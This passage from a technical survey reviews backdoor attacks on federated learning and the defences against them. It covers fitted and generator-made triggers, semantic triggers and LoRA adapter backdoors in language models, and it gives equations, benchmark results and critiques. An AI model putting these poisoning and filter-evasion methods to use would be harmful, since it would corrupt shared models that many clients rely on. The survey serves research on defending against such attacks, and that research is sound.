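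Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise, but the best choice also depends on the threat. Recovering quickly helps a server that faces brief attacks, but not one where attackers take part all the time. The rate also affects how to read other results. Liu and colleagues set theirs to 0.1, which probably helped both of the backdoors they compared to survive 120 rounds.

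### Measuring what remains

A high ASR while the attacker is still sending updates shows that the attack can keep pace with honest training. Lian and colleagues call this exposure, and use persistence for the ASR after the last malicious update, when only honest clients are training. In the two-feature model above, w₂ stays at 1.8 throughout the attack, even if it would vanish within a few rounds afterwards.

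Of the 19 studies they reviewed, 12 did not measure any period without attackers, so by this definition those 12 provide no evidence about persistence. Six of the other seven report periods of 30 to 120 rounds, which are too short to distinguish a backdoor that lasts 200 rounds from one that lasts 1,000.

Lifespan also has a weakness, because it combines how strong a backdoor was at the start with how fast it faded. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, the edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10 had an average ASR of 46.6% in the last 30 rounds of the attack under plain averaging, so its lifespan was zero however slowly it faded. On handwritten characters, the edge-case backdoor started at 91.6% and lasted 198 rounds, while the fixed patch started at 65.2% and lasted 48. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge cases generally persist better than fixed patches. That fits the theory, but some of the difference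 comes from the edge-case backdoor's higher starting ASR. Publishing the whole ASR curve, along with the ASR of an unattacked model, would separate initial strength from the speed of fading.

A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same number of malicious updates, schedule, client data and server learning rate for both. The test images must be new to the attackers, and honest training has to continue until the backdoors fade, or the measured lifespan is only a lower limit. Lian and colleagues also ask researchers to report clean accuracy at each point where they report the ASR, since a backdoor in a ruined model is of little use to an attacker. They recommend repeating each comparison with several random seeds and reporting every pair of results, because some attacks either take hold or fail completely, and an average hides this.

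They found no study of coordinated attacks that compared the attacks' persistence with that of Neurotoxin or Chameleon on the same schedule. When they ran their own version of Neurotoxin with one attacker, it did worse than a plain lone attacker, though they caution that their version may be weaker than the carefully tuned original. One possible reason they give is that it estimated the honest clients' direction from the previous global update, which is how Zhang and colleagues' paper describes the method.

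## 2023 onwards: triggers fitted to the shared model, natural triggers and text

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker first chose a trigger, such as a white square or a sentence, and then trained the model to respond to it. An attacker can also adjust the trigger to suit the model. Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos did this in 2022 with PerDoor, which uses the gradients of the model's loss to decide how to alter each input. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) had malicious clients optimise the pattern of a patch together with their local models. Two better-known attacks from the same year, A3FL and IBA, developed the idea further.

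### Why a fitted trigger needs a smaller change

Suppose four features of a linear model are zero in all ordinary data, and their weights still have their random initial values of 3, −2, 1 and 0. The attacker can set each feature anywhere between −1 and 1, and wants the trigger to add 10 to the output.

A fixed trigger that sets all four features to 1 adds 3 − 2 + 1 + 0 = 2. The attacker has to supply the other 8 by changing the weights, and the shortest way to do so is to raise each weight by 2, a change of length 4. An attacker who looks at the weights first would set the second feature to −1 instead, which adds 6 with the weights unchanged. The attacker then only needs to move each weight by 1 to supply the other 4, a change of length 2.

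The shorter update fits more easily within a clipping bound, and averaging weakens the attack less. If averaging with nine honest clients reduces the attacker's change to a tenth, the fixed trigger adds 2.8 and the fitted one adds 6.4.

To find a good trigger for an image classifier, the attacker uses gradient descent, as in ordinary training, but keeps the weights fixed and updates the trigger's pixels.

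### A3FL: preparing for the worst server

A trigger that works on the attacker's own model may not work on the global model after averaging. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap for Fang and Chen's attack with five malicious clients. The attack immediately succeeded 100% of the time on the attackers' local models, but less than 20% of the time on the global model in the first few rounds.

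The attacker would like to fit the trigger to the next global model, but it knows neither the honest clients' data nor the server's combining rule. A3FL prepares for something worse than either is likely to produce, which is a server that knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Write G for the current global model, x + δ for an image x with the trigger δ on it, y for the image's true label and t for the attacker's label. L is the loss. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises the average of

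L(G; x + δ, t) + λ · L(G′; x + δ, t)

where G′ is a copy of G trained to minimise the average of

L(G′; x + δ, y)

The first formula looks for a trigger that fools both the current model, G, and the copy, G′. In the second, the imagined server trains the copy to give triggered images their true labels. The attacker alternates between the two, improving the trigger for a few steps and then training the copy briefly to unlearn it. The factor λ shrinks as G′ moves away from G, because a copy with unlimited training could defeat any trigger and so would not help the attacker improve it. The malicious client then trains on a mixture of clean and triggered images and sends in its update.

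Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the image, and the attack lasted 100 rounds, so the server would pick any given client about ten times. With norm clipping on the server and a single malicious client, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.75%. The best of four earlier attacks, which included Neurotoxin and the split trigger, reached 13.9%. With five malicious clients, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack ended.

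The imagined server accounts for only part of this. In a test with 20 malicious clients and plain averaging, the ASR at the end of the attack was 100% with or without it in the objective. After 1,000 honest rounds, the ASR was 84.7% with it and 69.0% without it. So fitting the trigger to the current model accounts for most of the attack's success, and the imagined server mainly makes the backdoor last.

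A3FL's strength does not come from evading filters either. When the server used Krum, it selected the malicious update of each fitted-trigger attack only twice, less often than it selected those of fixed-trigger attacks. Two were enough for A3FL, whose ASR rose quickly to 100% once Krum had accepted an update.

### IBA: a different trigger for every image

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the patch with faint noise added to the image. A second neural network, called a generator, produces different noise for each image, and no pixel may change by more than a set limit.

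In the first phase of the attack, the malicious client honestly trains its copy of the classifier and sends in the updates, while training the generator to fool that classifier. In the second phase, the client also trains the classifier on the attack, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images with their true labels and the loss on altered images with the attacker's label. It updates the generator occasionally to keep up with the global model, and lowers the limit on the noise until it is barely visible. Optional additions keep the malicious update close to the global model, or confine it to weights that honest clients rarely change, as Neurotoxin does.

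One malicious client took part in every tenth round. Under plain averaging, the ASR reached 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 94.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. Krum limited the basic attack's ASR to 27.1% on CIFAR-10, but the additions raised it to as much as 66.0%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell only from 87.5% to 83.2% in the 250 rounds after the attacker left, while a split trigger's ASR fell from 69.6% to 42.6%.

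### The two attacks in a common benchmark

Dao and colleagues included both attacks in their CIFAR-10 tests, with ten malicious clients out of 100. These are the average success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

| Defence | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 96.9% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 90.0% | 100% |
| Median | 98.9% | 100% |
| Krum | 31.9% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 64.5% | 60.8% |
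| FLAME | 99.6% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.5% | 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 17.2% | 100% |

A fixed patch had reached 58.2% without a defence. IBA reached 100% against every defence that Dao and colleagues tried except the robust learning rate. That defence was only partly effective, as both attacks still peaked at 100% against it. Dao and colleagues suspect it helped because reversing some of the updates breaks the link between the target class and the features that the trigger imitates. The rule also greatly reduces clean accuracy, which may be another reason.

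They conclude that the two attacks defeat all the detectors, which overstates their result for A3FL. BackdoorIndicator, which tests submitted models with a task the server has planted, held A3FL to 17.2%. That is hard to call a success, though, because the detector flagged 99.1% of the honest updates in rounds without an attacker.

A3FL did less well on handwritten characters, where its ASR was 60.1%, below the 65.2% of a fixed patch, while IBA reached 97.6%. Dao and colleagues explain that small greyscale images leave less room for fitting a trigger, which would account for A3FL's result but not for IBA's.

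Dao and colleagues also found a bug in A3FL's published code, which let the pixels of triggered images range from −2 to 2. They say valid values in that program lie between 0 and 1, so the trigger could be far brighter or darker than anything a camera records. Fixing the bug made the attack significantly weaker, though they don't say by how much. They found a more general mistake in most attacks, which add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image for the network. A real attacker can only alter the image before it is rescaled.

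The benchmark presumably used the repaired version. If so, its 96.9% result shows that A3FL works without the bug when a tenth of the clients are malicious. The benchmark didn't repeat the test behind the original paper's most striking claim, which involved one malicious client in a hundred.

Dao and colleagues doubt that either attack is practical in its published form. The malicious clients have to share their trigger or generator with one another, and IBA keeps training the generator until it reaches a set success rate, which could take longer than a server will wait.

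### How much of this is a backdoor?

In the benchmark, IBA's ASR was as high as 60% before the attacker had poisoned anything. At that point, its altered images were adversarial examples. Similarly, in the linear model, the fitted trigger added 6 of the desired 10 before the attacker changed any weight.

This follows from IBA's design, because the generator is first trained to fool an honestly trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues set the target for that phase at 85%. Yet they report an ASR of 9.5% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, which is close to chance for ten classes. That baseline probably doesn't use a trained generator, and if so, it makes the poisoning look more effective than it was.

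The results under BackdoorIndicator suggest the same. The defence removed 99.3% of IBA's malicious updates, so about two would have got through in 300 rounds with an average of one malicious client per round, yet the ASR was still 100%. The defence also made the model less accurate, which may have made it easier to fool. It removed a slightly smaller share of A3FL's malicious updates, 93.5%, but A3FL's ASR fell to 17.2%. A3FL therefore seems to depend much more on poisoning than IBA does. Its trigger covers 25 of an image's 1,024 pixels, whereas IBA's noise can use all of them.

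*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the two effects. Its malicious clients, 30 out of 100, waited until the global model had nearly converged and then fitted one trigger to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each trigger covered the whole image but changed no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. Some came to resemble their target class, such as a ship. The triggers worked 88.8% of the time on average after poisoning, compared with 77.4% on an unpoisoned model.

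Hao and colleagues call the second case a zero-shot backdoor attack, but "transferable adversarial example" would be more accurate because it involved no attack on training. Poisoning added 11.4 points, but this figure may overstate its effect because they fitted the triggers to a different model from the clean one they tested. Triggers fitted to the clean model itself might have done better than 77.4%. The comparison also appears to rest on one model of each kind.

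A cleaner experiment would train two models from the same starting point, with the same clients in the same order. The malicious clients would poison one model and train the other honestly. The researchers would then fit a new trigger to each finished model, with equal data, pixel limits and computing time. The ASR on the honest model would show how well the trigger works as an adversarial example, and the difference between the two models' ASRs would show how much the poisoning adds. The researchers could repeat the comparison after several hundred more honest rounds to see how much of the difference lasts.

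IBA's backdoor may outlast others partly because much of its effect comes from adversarial weaknesses the model already had. Training by honest clients tends to gradually weaken planted behaviour, but it has no particular tendency to remove adversarial examples, since ordinary networks have plenty of them.

The distinction also determines which defences can help. Every client receives the global model, so any client can fit a trigger to it without sending a bad update, and no filter on updates will stop that. The server would need a model that resists adversarial examples, or a way to clean the model's inputs. Hao and colleagues tried an input purifier called NRP, which cut the ASR of their poisoned model from 88.8% to 72.9% but also lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.0%.

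### Sunglasses and a blue cap

Fitted triggers are open to an old objection, that the attacker has to edit every image it wants the model to get wrong. The semantic backdoors of 2018 avoided this, but researchers mostly tested them against plain averaging and a few early defences. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested SABLE, an attack that uses natural-looking triggers, against newer defences.

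One task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the attacker wanted the model to answer "black" for anyone in sunglasses. The other was to recognise German traffic signs, and the attacker wanted the model to mistake a stop sign with a small blue cap above it for a priority sign or something similar. The researchers used an image-editing model to add the sunglasses and caps to ordinary photographs, and threw out edits with obvious flaws.

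An attacker can't fit a pair of sunglasses to the model by gradient descent, so SABLE adjusts the training instead. The malicious client holds many images in two versions, x without the trigger and x′ with it, and minimises

L_class + a · L_sep + b · L_reg

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, with true labels for clean images and the attacker's label for triggered ones. The last is the average squared difference between the client's weights and the global model's, and it keeps the update inconspicuous. The middle term is new:

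L_sep = max(0, c − ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²)

Here φ(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and c is a margin. With c = 4, a pair of images at a squared distance of 1 adds a penalty of 3, and a pair at 4 or more adds none. Since the two versions differ only in the sunglasses, pushing them apart trains the network to respond to the sunglasses and ignore the face. SABLE also limits changes to the weights that matter most for clean images, much as Neurotoxin does.

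Eight clients took part in every round, and two of them were malicious. For hair colour, each client had 1,000 photographs, and each malicious client had 300 with sunglasses. Herath and colleagues compared SABLE with plain training on the same poisoned images, without scaling. These are the results for ResNet-18 (FilterFL is a defence from 2025 that tries to filter backdoor components out of the updates):

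| Server's rule | ASR, plain | ASR, SABLE | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 77.2% | 81.3% | 85.2% | 84.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 82.6% |

The plain attack does well in the first two rows, and SABLE's lead there is about the size of the variation between measurements. SABLE's extra terms help under Multi-Krum and FilterFL. Under Multi-Krum they also lower clean accuracy, to eight points below its level when only the six honest clients trained, and a provider might notice that. On traffic signs, SABLE had an ASR of 98.4% under Multi-Krum, against 63.4% for the plain attack. FLAME stopped neither attack on traffic signs, where both had ASRs above 98%.

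Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches can badly underestimate the threat. Their experiments support this only in part. A quarter of the clients were malicious and took part in every round, far more than most other studies allow. Herath and colleagues also give no ASR for an unpoisoned model. With four hair colours, such a model would classify some people in sunglasses as black-haired anyway, so the rates in the table are hard to judge in absolute terms. This is less of a problem for the traffic signs, since an unpoisoned model should rarely mistake a stop sign for a priority sign.

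The same editing model produced the triggers for training and testing, and it may leave faint traces in the images that a network can learn. The experiments therefore don't show whether the backdoored model responds only to sunglasses or partly to signs of editing. Testing it on photographs of people actually wearing sunglasses would settle the question, and Herath and colleagues list physical tests as future work.

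### Text and small adapters

Text triggers, like sunglasses, are hard to fit to the shared model because an attacker can't adjust a word in small steps. A text trigger is usually a word, a phrase or a whole sentence, and the attacker's chosen output can be a label, the next word or a longer passage. The 2018 attack on word prediction used the beginning of a sentence as its trigger. Dao and colleagues attacked a model that sorts tweets by mood, using a sentence in which the writer states their ethnicity. The model was supposed to label any tweet that began with this sentence as positive.

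That model was ALBERT, a small language model already trained on general text. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular task) for 2,000 rounds of honest training, with 50 of 660,120 Twitter users in each round, and it reached 72.7% accuracy. Then the attackers, a tenth of all users, sent scaled-up updates for 200 rounds. Clean accuracy fell by more than three points when the attack began. The ASR stayed above 95% during the attack and for the 200 rounds of honest training that followed.

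The persistence is notable, but conditions favoured the attack, which used about 66,000 malicious users whose training examples all carried the trigger. If half the test tweets are positive, a model that ignores the trigger would also score about 50%. The benchmark's defence tables cover only images, so they don't show whether clipping would stop scaled updates on text as it did on images.

Today's language models are far larger than ALBERT, and sending billions of weights back and forth every round is impractical. Clients therefore often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the model uses

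W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With B only eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the two together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The clients train and send only these.

Even the smallest possible adapter, in which A is a single row and B a single column, has room for a backdoor. For an input x to the layer, the adapter adds B · (A·x) to the output, where A·x is one number. If A·x is zero for ordinary inputs and large for triggered ones, the adapter does nothing until the trigger appears, and B then pushes the output towards the attacker's choice. A·x plays the same role here as x₂ in the two-feature model.

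*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports experiments in which poisoned training data reliably planted backdoors in adapters, although researchers had tended to assume that adapters' small size limits attacks. The experiments concerned adapters that one party trains and shares online, where public collections hold hundreds of thousands of them and users often install them with little checking. They do not show that a backdoor in one client's adapter would survive averaging with honest clients' adapters.

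There is much less evidence on the federated case. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) covers models that clients fine-tune on instructions and suitable answers. *FedGraph* (2026) adapts existing data-poisoning attacks to the federated fine-tuning of large language models, and proposes a defence that uses a graph-based rule to combine the updates. In October 2026 it still described the effect of backdoors in this setting as underexplored.

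The older defences also don't carry over directly to adapters. If the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, it doesn't get the average of the clients' changes, which are the products BA. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client sends A = B = 1 while another sends A = B = 3. Their changes are 1 and 9, with an average of 5, but the averaged factors give 2 × 2 = 4. Two adapters can also have different matrices but change the model in the same way, because doubling B and halving A leaves BA the same. Filters such as Krum and FLAME, which measure distances or angles between clients' updates, could then pick up differences that don't affect the model. A server can avoid this by computing BA for each client before comparing them, but it then has to handle full-sized matrices again.

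## 2023 onwards: testing what the model does, and repairing it

A server or its clients can run the model and check how it behaves, instead of filtering updates by comparing their numbers. This avoids the problem with adapters, because two sets of weights that compute the same function give the same test results. But the tester doesn't know the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no efficient test can find every backdoor an attacker could hide. In practice, testers therefore look for side effects of planting a backdoor or try to reconstruct the trigger.

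### Clients that vote on the model

In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), clients test each new global model on their own data. The server sends the model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with a series of earlier models it accepted. For every class, each client records how often a model misses that class and how often it wrongly predicts it. With ten classes, the change in these error rates from one model to the next is a list of 20 numbers. Honest training changes the error rates a little each round, so a client votes against a new model if its list lies unusually far from the earlier ones. If at least q clients vote against the model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

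Malicious clients can vote too, and honest clients with little relevant data make mistakes. Suppose that n clients vote, b of them are malicious, and a share ρ of the honest ones judge correctly. Then q has to satisfy

b + (1 − ρ)(n − b) < q ≤ ρ(n − b)

The left side is the number of voters who might wrongly reject a good model, and the right side is the number who will correctly reject a bad one. With ten voters, two of them malicious, and ρ = 75%, the limits are 4 and 6, so q can be 5 or 6. If ρ falls to 60%, the limits are 5.2 and 4.8, and no value of q works.

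The server needs only the global model and the votes, so the method works with secure aggregation. However, the server can't tell who sent the bad update, so it discards the whole round, including the honest clients' work. An attacker who doesn't mind being detected could therefore cancel every round they take part in.

Andreina and colleagues tested the method against model replacement by a single client. On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted cars in front of striped walls classified as birds, and none of the voters had such pictures. With a history of 20 model changes and q = 5, the voters caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean ones. A server testing alone on a small dataset also caught every poisoned model but rejected 11% to 19% of the clean ones. When the attacker first made sure that its update would pass the test on its own data, the voters missed at most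 one attack in nine.

Detection depends heavily on the length of the history. With a history of ten changes, the voters missed every attack on handwritten characters, although those attacks mislabelled an entire class, but they caught them all when the history was extended to 20. A history of 20 requires each voter to have 22 models, which for ResNet-18 means downloading nearly a gigabyte unless the client has kept some from earlier rounds.

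Model replacement changes the whole model in one step, so it is probably easier to notice than a gradual attack. Voting works only to the extent that planting a backdoor disturbs ordinary predictions, and an attacker who stays within a clipping bound for many rounds may disturb them very little.

In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients look for subtler disturbances by checking each client's local model separately. They examine the outputs of its hidden layers, the layers between the input and the final answer. Two models can give the same answer to a photograph but process it differently, so hidden layers provide far more to compare than error rates do. Each client runs statistical tests on these outputs and votes on every model, so the server can drop one update and keep the rest.

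Showing one client's model to the others would normally be a serious breach of privacy, so the check runs in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that the device's owner can't read. Every client that does the checking needs this hardware, and the others have to trust it. The checks also add traffic. If ten clients each check ten local models, the server has to send out 100 more models per round.

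*CrowdGuard* reports that its method identifies poisoned models even when the data is non-IID. Lian and colleagues list tests of the method against adaptive attacks and multiple backdoors, but none against split triggers.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can search for it. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for centrally trained models, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model put clean images into a given class. It alters an image x to

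x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is a pattern and m is a mask that determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. For a class t, gradient descent then looks for the m and p that minimise

L(x′, t) + a · Σ|m|

The first term is small when the model classifies the altered images as class t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The search runs once for every class. If the mask has to cover about 100 pixels for nine of the classes but only nine pixels for "bird", somebody has probably planted a trigger for "bird".

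*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) moved this search to the honest clients. Each client uses its own data to search the global model for triggers, stamps them onto its images, and trains on these images with their correct labels. In the two-feature model, this supplies the examples with x₂ ≠ 0 that honest clients lacked, so their training pulls w₂ back towards zero. The resulting model also tends to have low confidence in its predictions on triggered images. In tests where the attack continued round after round, *FLIP* therefore discarded predictions with confidence below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the dataset.

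The server receives only the usual updates and doesn't have to inspect them individually, so the method should be compatible with secure aggregation. However, it requires more computation on every honest client and reduces accuracy somewhat.

In the main test, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious. The table compares FLIP with Krum, the 2017 rule that keeps a single update:

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, FLIP | ASR, Krum | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FLIP | Clean accuracy, Krum |
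|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 18.8% | 77.8% | 71.3% | 40.3% |

In this test, Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST and about equally well on Fashion-MNIST, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences failed. FLIP had a clear advantage on CIFAR-10, where Krum ruined the model and the other eight defences left the ASR at 63% or more. FLIP did not have this advantage against attackers who each struck only once. It cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 7.8% and lowered accuracy by four points, while the trimmed mean cut the ASR to 5.8% with no loss of accuracy.

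FLIP also has a proof for a linear classifier trained by one honest and one malicious client. If the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one, the defence will not lower the model's loss on triggered inputs, so it can't help the attacker. The proof doesn't establish how far the ASR will fall. In an experiment with the same set-up, the ASR fell from about 64% to 5%.

The method searches for a fixed patch that can be stamped at the same place on every image, so it doesn't cover triggers such as a pair of sunglasses or a car's colour. Zhang and colleagues left more varied triggers to later work.

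### A test planted by the server

Songze Li and Yanbo Dai, who had also devised the Chameleon attack, proposed BackdoorIndicator in 2024. Here the server plants a harmless backdoor of its own and watches what happens to it. *Coward* (2025), a paper on a rival method, explains how this works:

1. The server trains the global model to give chosen labels to images unlike anything in the clients' data, and sends out the result.
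2. Each client trains the model and returns it. Ordinary training tends to wear the planted task away, but training on a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it.
3. The server runs each returned model on the planted images. If the accuracy for any class is above a threshold, it flags the client and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

Dai and Li had seen something similar in Chameleon, where benign images with the backdoor's target label helped sustain the backdoor. The server needs no data from the clients, but it has to test their models one at a time, which basic secure aggregation prevents.

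*Coward* identifies a weakness in the planted images. Neural networks often assign unfamiliar inputs to an arbitrary class with high confidence, so an honest client's model may give the planted label by accident, and the server will flag it. *Coward* proposes relying on collisions between backdoors instead of their coexistence.

The benchmark of Dao and colleagues suggests that false alarms are a severe problem. They measured recall, the share of malicious updates that the detector flagged, and precision, the share of flagged updates that were malicious, in rounds with at least one attacker:

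| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Recall | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% |
| Split trigger | 100% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Edge cases | 99.2% | 13.6% | 24.4% |
| A3FL | 93.5% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| IBA | 99.3% | 13.5% | 100% |

Despite its high recall, BackdoorIndicator was no more precise than a server that flagged every client. About 15% of the updates in these rounds were malicious, so flagging every client would have given a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%. BackdoorIndicator did worse with the fixed patch, flagging honest updates more often than malicious ones, and the ASR was 81.6%, compared with 58.2% without a defence.

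The low ASRs for the split trigger and edge cases are therefore weak evidence of successful detection. A server that rejects almost every update barely changes its model, so a backdoor has little chance to enter. The false alarms could come from the bias that *Coward* describes or from a threshold that didn't suit the benchmark's data, and the results don't show which.

### Neighbours that compare notes

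Some systems have no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own model, exchanges models with a few neighbours, and averages what it receives. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) found that one attacker among 16 nodes could spread a backdoor through such a network. The average ASR passed 60% across the honest nodes' models and 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours.

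No node sees all the updates, which makes filtering harder. But each attacker sends its model to several neighbours, which can compare what they find in it. Biswas and colleagues built ARGUS on this idea. Each node searches every model it receives for a small pattern that pushes images towards one class. This search alone produces many false alarms on non-IID data. For example, a neighbour whose pictures are mostly ships will send a model that leans towards "ship", so many patterns may seem to trigger that answer.

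The node therefore collects the patterns found by the sender's other neighbours. These tend to have similar shapes in the same part of the image if the backdoor is real, and to look like unrelated noise if it isn't. The node rejects the model only if enough neighbours report a pattern similar to its own. It stops trusting a neighbour whose models fail repeatedly, and eventually cuts off contact.

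Setting the similarity threshold doesn't require knowing the trigger. Before training, Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random patterns, measured how similar the patterns in each pair were, and set the threshold high in the resulting range, at about 0.42 for CIFAR-10.

They tested ARGUS with two attackers among 16 nodes, each of which had three neighbours. The trigger was a small square in the corner. The last column gives the accuracy with an ideal detector, which knows who the attackers are:

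| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, Multi-Krum | ASR, ARGUS | Clean accuracy, ARGUS | Clean accuracy, ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very uneven data | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, less uneven data | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

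Nodes did much better when they compared findings with their neighbours. On the most uneven data, nodes that relied on their own search rejected 82% of all updates, and their accuracy was 13 points lower than with an ideal detector. With their neighbours' help they rejected 14%, about as many as the ideal detector. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a node rejected an honest neighbour's model 1.1% of the time and accepted an attacker's model 20% of the time. Attackers were still soon excluded, because each node remembers earlier rejections.

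The attackers in these tests protected their backdoor by ignoring the models they received, so their own models drifted away from the rest. Biswas and colleagues think this drift is why Multi-Krum did so well on two of the datasets. ARGUS also needs every node to have enough honest neighbours. Its search covers only small added patterns, which Biswas and colleagues say excludes semantic backdoors.

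The additional loss of privacy is small because neighbours already see one another's complete models. For the same reason, this kind of network starts with less privacy than a server with secure aggregation.

### Cleaning a finished model

A provider can also try to repair a model after training, without knowing who attacked it or whether anybody did. Gu and colleagues had observed that backdoored images activate neurons that ordinary images barely activate. To prune such neurons, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons by activity, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall.

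A federated server may have no clean images with which to rank neurons for deletion, so Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, had the clients rank them. Each client sends the order of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, from least to most active, and the server averages the positions. The order reveals less about a client's data than the activity levels would, and it limits, but doesn't eliminate, a malicious client's influence on the result. Suppose nine honest clients put the backdoor neuron in position 1 of 50, and the attacker puts it in position 50. The average is 5.9, so the server may delete several useful neurons first. In a second version, each client votes only on whether to keep or delete each neuron, so the clients in this example would vote nine to one to delete the backdoor neuron.

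Wu and colleagues found that whether pruning worked depended on the attacker's target. Pruning completely removed a backdoor that made the model classify 9s as 1s, but failed when the target was 5, because that backdoor shared neurons with ordinary digits. They therefore also limited extreme weights in the network. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning and limiting the weights together cut the average ASR from 99.7% to 1.9%, and accuracy fell by 5.5%. When the clients also fine-tuned the model after pruning, accuracy fell by only 1.7%, but the ASR was 6.4%.

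Another way to repair a model is to fine-tune it on clean data alone. This relies on the same forgetting that makes backdoors fade during honest training, so it can't remove behaviour that the clean data never contradict. Neural Cleanse addresses this limitation by reconstructing the trigger and then training the model on triggered images with their correct labels, much as honest clients do in FLIP.

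Lian and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 models that four attackers had backdoored, with either the whole trigger or one piece each. The defender had 100 clean images. Fine-tuning left the backdoors in place, with or without pruning first. On ResNet-18, for example, the whole trigger's ASR fell from 87.0% to 86.0% with fine-tuning alone and to 85.6% with pruning first. Both methods also lowered accuracy by about five to six points.

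Neural Cleanse did much better:

| Network and position of the pieces | Attackers' trigger | ASR before | ASR after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | whole | 87.0% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18, close together | one piece each | 86.4% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | whole | 85.7% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | one piece each | 92.7% | 58.4% |
| VGG-11, close together | whole | 81.1% | 27.7% |
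| VGG-11, close together | one piece each | 75.4% | 19.0% |

The repair lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Splitting the trigger made the backdoor easier to remove when the pieces were close together, but much harder when they were in the corners. With the pieces in the corners, the split trigger's ASR was only seven points higher than the whole trigger's before the repair, but 23 points higher afterwards. It was higher in all five runs, by 13 to 48 points. Lian and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern, and pieces in four corners, each of which the model has partly learned separately, are harder to capture in a single mask.

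These results don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, who could draw on all the clients' data. The attackers in Wu and colleagues' tests also scaled up their updates, which may leave the extreme weights that Wu and colleagues' method limits. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the attackers didn't scale up their updates. The defender tried one configuration of each method and had 100 images, and more data might have helped.

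### Combining filters with repair

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, proposed a theory of when filters and repair work. They describe an attack by how far its updates deviate from the honest ones:

δ = ‖ E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update] ‖

E is the expected value, since both averages depend on what data the clients happen to have. If the honest updates in the two-feature model are zero and the attacker sends w₂ = 10, δ is 10. Scaling the attacker's update up tenfold raises δ to 100.

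Filters and robust averaging rules work best against large deviations, because a malicious update far from the others is easy to spot or limit. Fenaux and colleagues assume that each such defence has a threshold δ₁ above which it stops every backdoor. Repair works best against small deviations, because undoing a large change would also damage what the model has learned. Each repair method therefore has a threshold δ₂ below which it removes every backdoor.

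An attacker facing both defences can succeed only if the attack's δ lies between δ₂ and δ₁. If the filter stops everything above 3 and the repair removes everything below 1, an attack with δ = 2 may survive. If a better repair method removed everything below 4, there would be no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that δ₂ ≥ δ₁ for some pair of defences, which would close the gap.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the server's rule and every honest update in advance broke each of seven defences with one to four malicious clients out of 20. One was FLAME, which combines a filter with clipping and noise. Under the theory, FLAME is vulnerable because none of these parts removes a backdoor introduced through small deviations.

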